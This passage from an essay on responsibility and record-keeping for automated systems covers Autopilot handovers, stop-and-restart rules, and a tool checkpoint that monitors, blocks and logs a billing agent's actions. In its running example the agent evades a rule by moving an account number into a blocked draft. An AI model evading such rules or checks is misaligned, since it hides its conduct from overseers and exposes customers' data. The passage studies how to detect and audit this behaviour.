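The log should record more than a name and a time for each approval or override. A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes a control that a policy describes, the mechanism that carries it out and the evidence that it worked in a given case. "Approved by J. Smith, 14:02" is evidence that someone used her login, but not of what she could see, whether she judged the draft for herself or why she accepted it. The commentary adds that a person who approves a task's goal at the start may not have approved the tools, data and messages the agent then used. For an override, the log should keep the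 output the reviewer rejected, what she did instead and a short reason. She could choose the reason from a list, since a long form would discourage her from overriding.

### Who was in control when it went wrong

Records matter most for assigning blame when a system hands control to a person shortly before the harm. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. At 100 km/h, a car covers 28 metres in a second. Drivers in the simulator study of takeovers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take control, so for practical purposes nobody took over from Autopilot in those crashes.

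A record of who was driving at the moment of impact would accurately name the human driver, but it would mislead almost everyone who read it. The average doesn't show that Autopilot disengaged to shift the blame, because it covers only 16 crashes and doesn't explain why the system disengaged. Autopilot also requires the driver to supervise it throughout, so the driver may have been legally responsible the whole time.

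The drivers were also partly at fault. In NHTSA's later analysis from the same investigation, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of 109 crashes. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Those figures are consistent with careless drivers, but also with a system that encourages carelessness. According to Fortune (2022), NHTSA set out to examine whether Autopilot makes drivers' supervision less effective. Its investigators could study this only because the cars had stored data from before the impact.

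Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone explains why the last moment is a poor basis for blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation even though that person had little control over it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

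Recording rules for automated driving partly address this. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane without constant supervision. Such a car must store a timestamp whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre or a minimum-risk stop. After asking the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before beginning that stop. The regulation does not apply to driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, but NHTSA's standing order on crash reports in the United States does. Under that order, a system counts as engaged if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a crash is still included in the statistics if the system switches off in the last second.

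These rules establish when control changed hands, but not whether the driver was able to take it. The same gap can arise at the billing desk if the agent prepares the email and PDF, marks the case "needs human review" at 16:59 and stops, and the employee clicks "send" at 17:00. The log names her as the sender. A fairer record would show that the agent built the attachment, when it handed the case over, what it told her, what was on her screen and how long she had to review it. She would still bear some responsibility for clicking, but the company could not use the log to put all of it on her.

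### What the rules leave out

The law gives operators little guidance on the order of steps when stopping a system. Perez found that none of the 40 documents surveyed specifies in what order to halt an agent's parts, fully covers what to preserve, or settles who may return the system to service and on what evidence. The EU's AI Act requires a deployer to inform the system's provider before the authorities, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

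Some rules and proposals partly protect the record when a system is stopped. Chinese rules in force since July 2026 for AI services that imitate people require a provider that limits or stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in the same month, would require developers to preserve a model's weights and operating data after an ordered stop, but it sets no conditions for restarting. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system after a serious incident, if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That would stop a provider from quietly replacing a faulty model, but it would not recover a context that was lost when someone cut the power.

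Companies will be tempted to restart an agent before investigating it, because restarting takes seconds and investigating may take days. Brezinski and Killalea noticed the same temptation in 2002, when reinstalling a computer had become much easier than preserving the evidence on it. NIST advises organisations to fix the root cause, check the restored system before using it again, and then monitor it. Perez wants any emergency order to state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the operator has met them. Anthropic's two suspended models returned in roughly this way in 2026, after the government validated the company's fix, although no law required it.

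The company can use the preserved evidence to test the repaired billing agent before restarting it. It can give the agent the same complaint, customer record and blocked draft, and see whether the agent moves the account number again. One clean run proves little because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. If the agent still evades the rule one time in 20, it has a 36% chance of passing all 20 of 20 replays (0.95²⁰) and about a 5% chance of passing all 60 of 60. The company can't run this test if the stop destroyed the context.

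### A checkpoint that both stops and records

Interruptibility and auditability support each other when the same component provides both. Nian and colleagues compare evidence from the agent's code before it runs, its actions while it runs, and the traces that survive afterwards. Only a check during the run can both monitor live actions and create protected evidence of them. A checkpoint between the agent and its tools can do this, adding a few milliseconds to each call.

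For each email, the checkpoint logs what the agent proposes to do, then its own decision to allow, block or hold the email. It passes allowed emails on to the mail server and logs the server's reply. Because the log includes blocked drafts as well as sent ones, the auditor can tell the four runs in the table apart. To stop the agent, the employee sets the checkpoint to refuse everything. The agent's later attempts then appear in the log as refusals, without an extra step to save them.

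The order in which the log is written also makes a power cut less destructive. If the power fails after the checkpoint has approved an email but before it has recorded the reply, the log ends with an approved email and no result. The auditor then knows which email is in doubt and can check the mail server to see whether it was sent. The context could still be lost unless the checkpoint also stores a copy of it with each proposal, which would put more personal data in the log.

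The checkpoint covers only actions that pass through it. The company also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. If the checkpoint refuses every action it can't record, a full disk will halt all refunds. If it lets them through unrecorded, anyone who wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to fill the disk. For the billing agent, refusing is better, because customers can wait an hour for a refund. A car that detects a pedestrian should brake first and write the log entry afterwards, even if a crash might destroy the entry.
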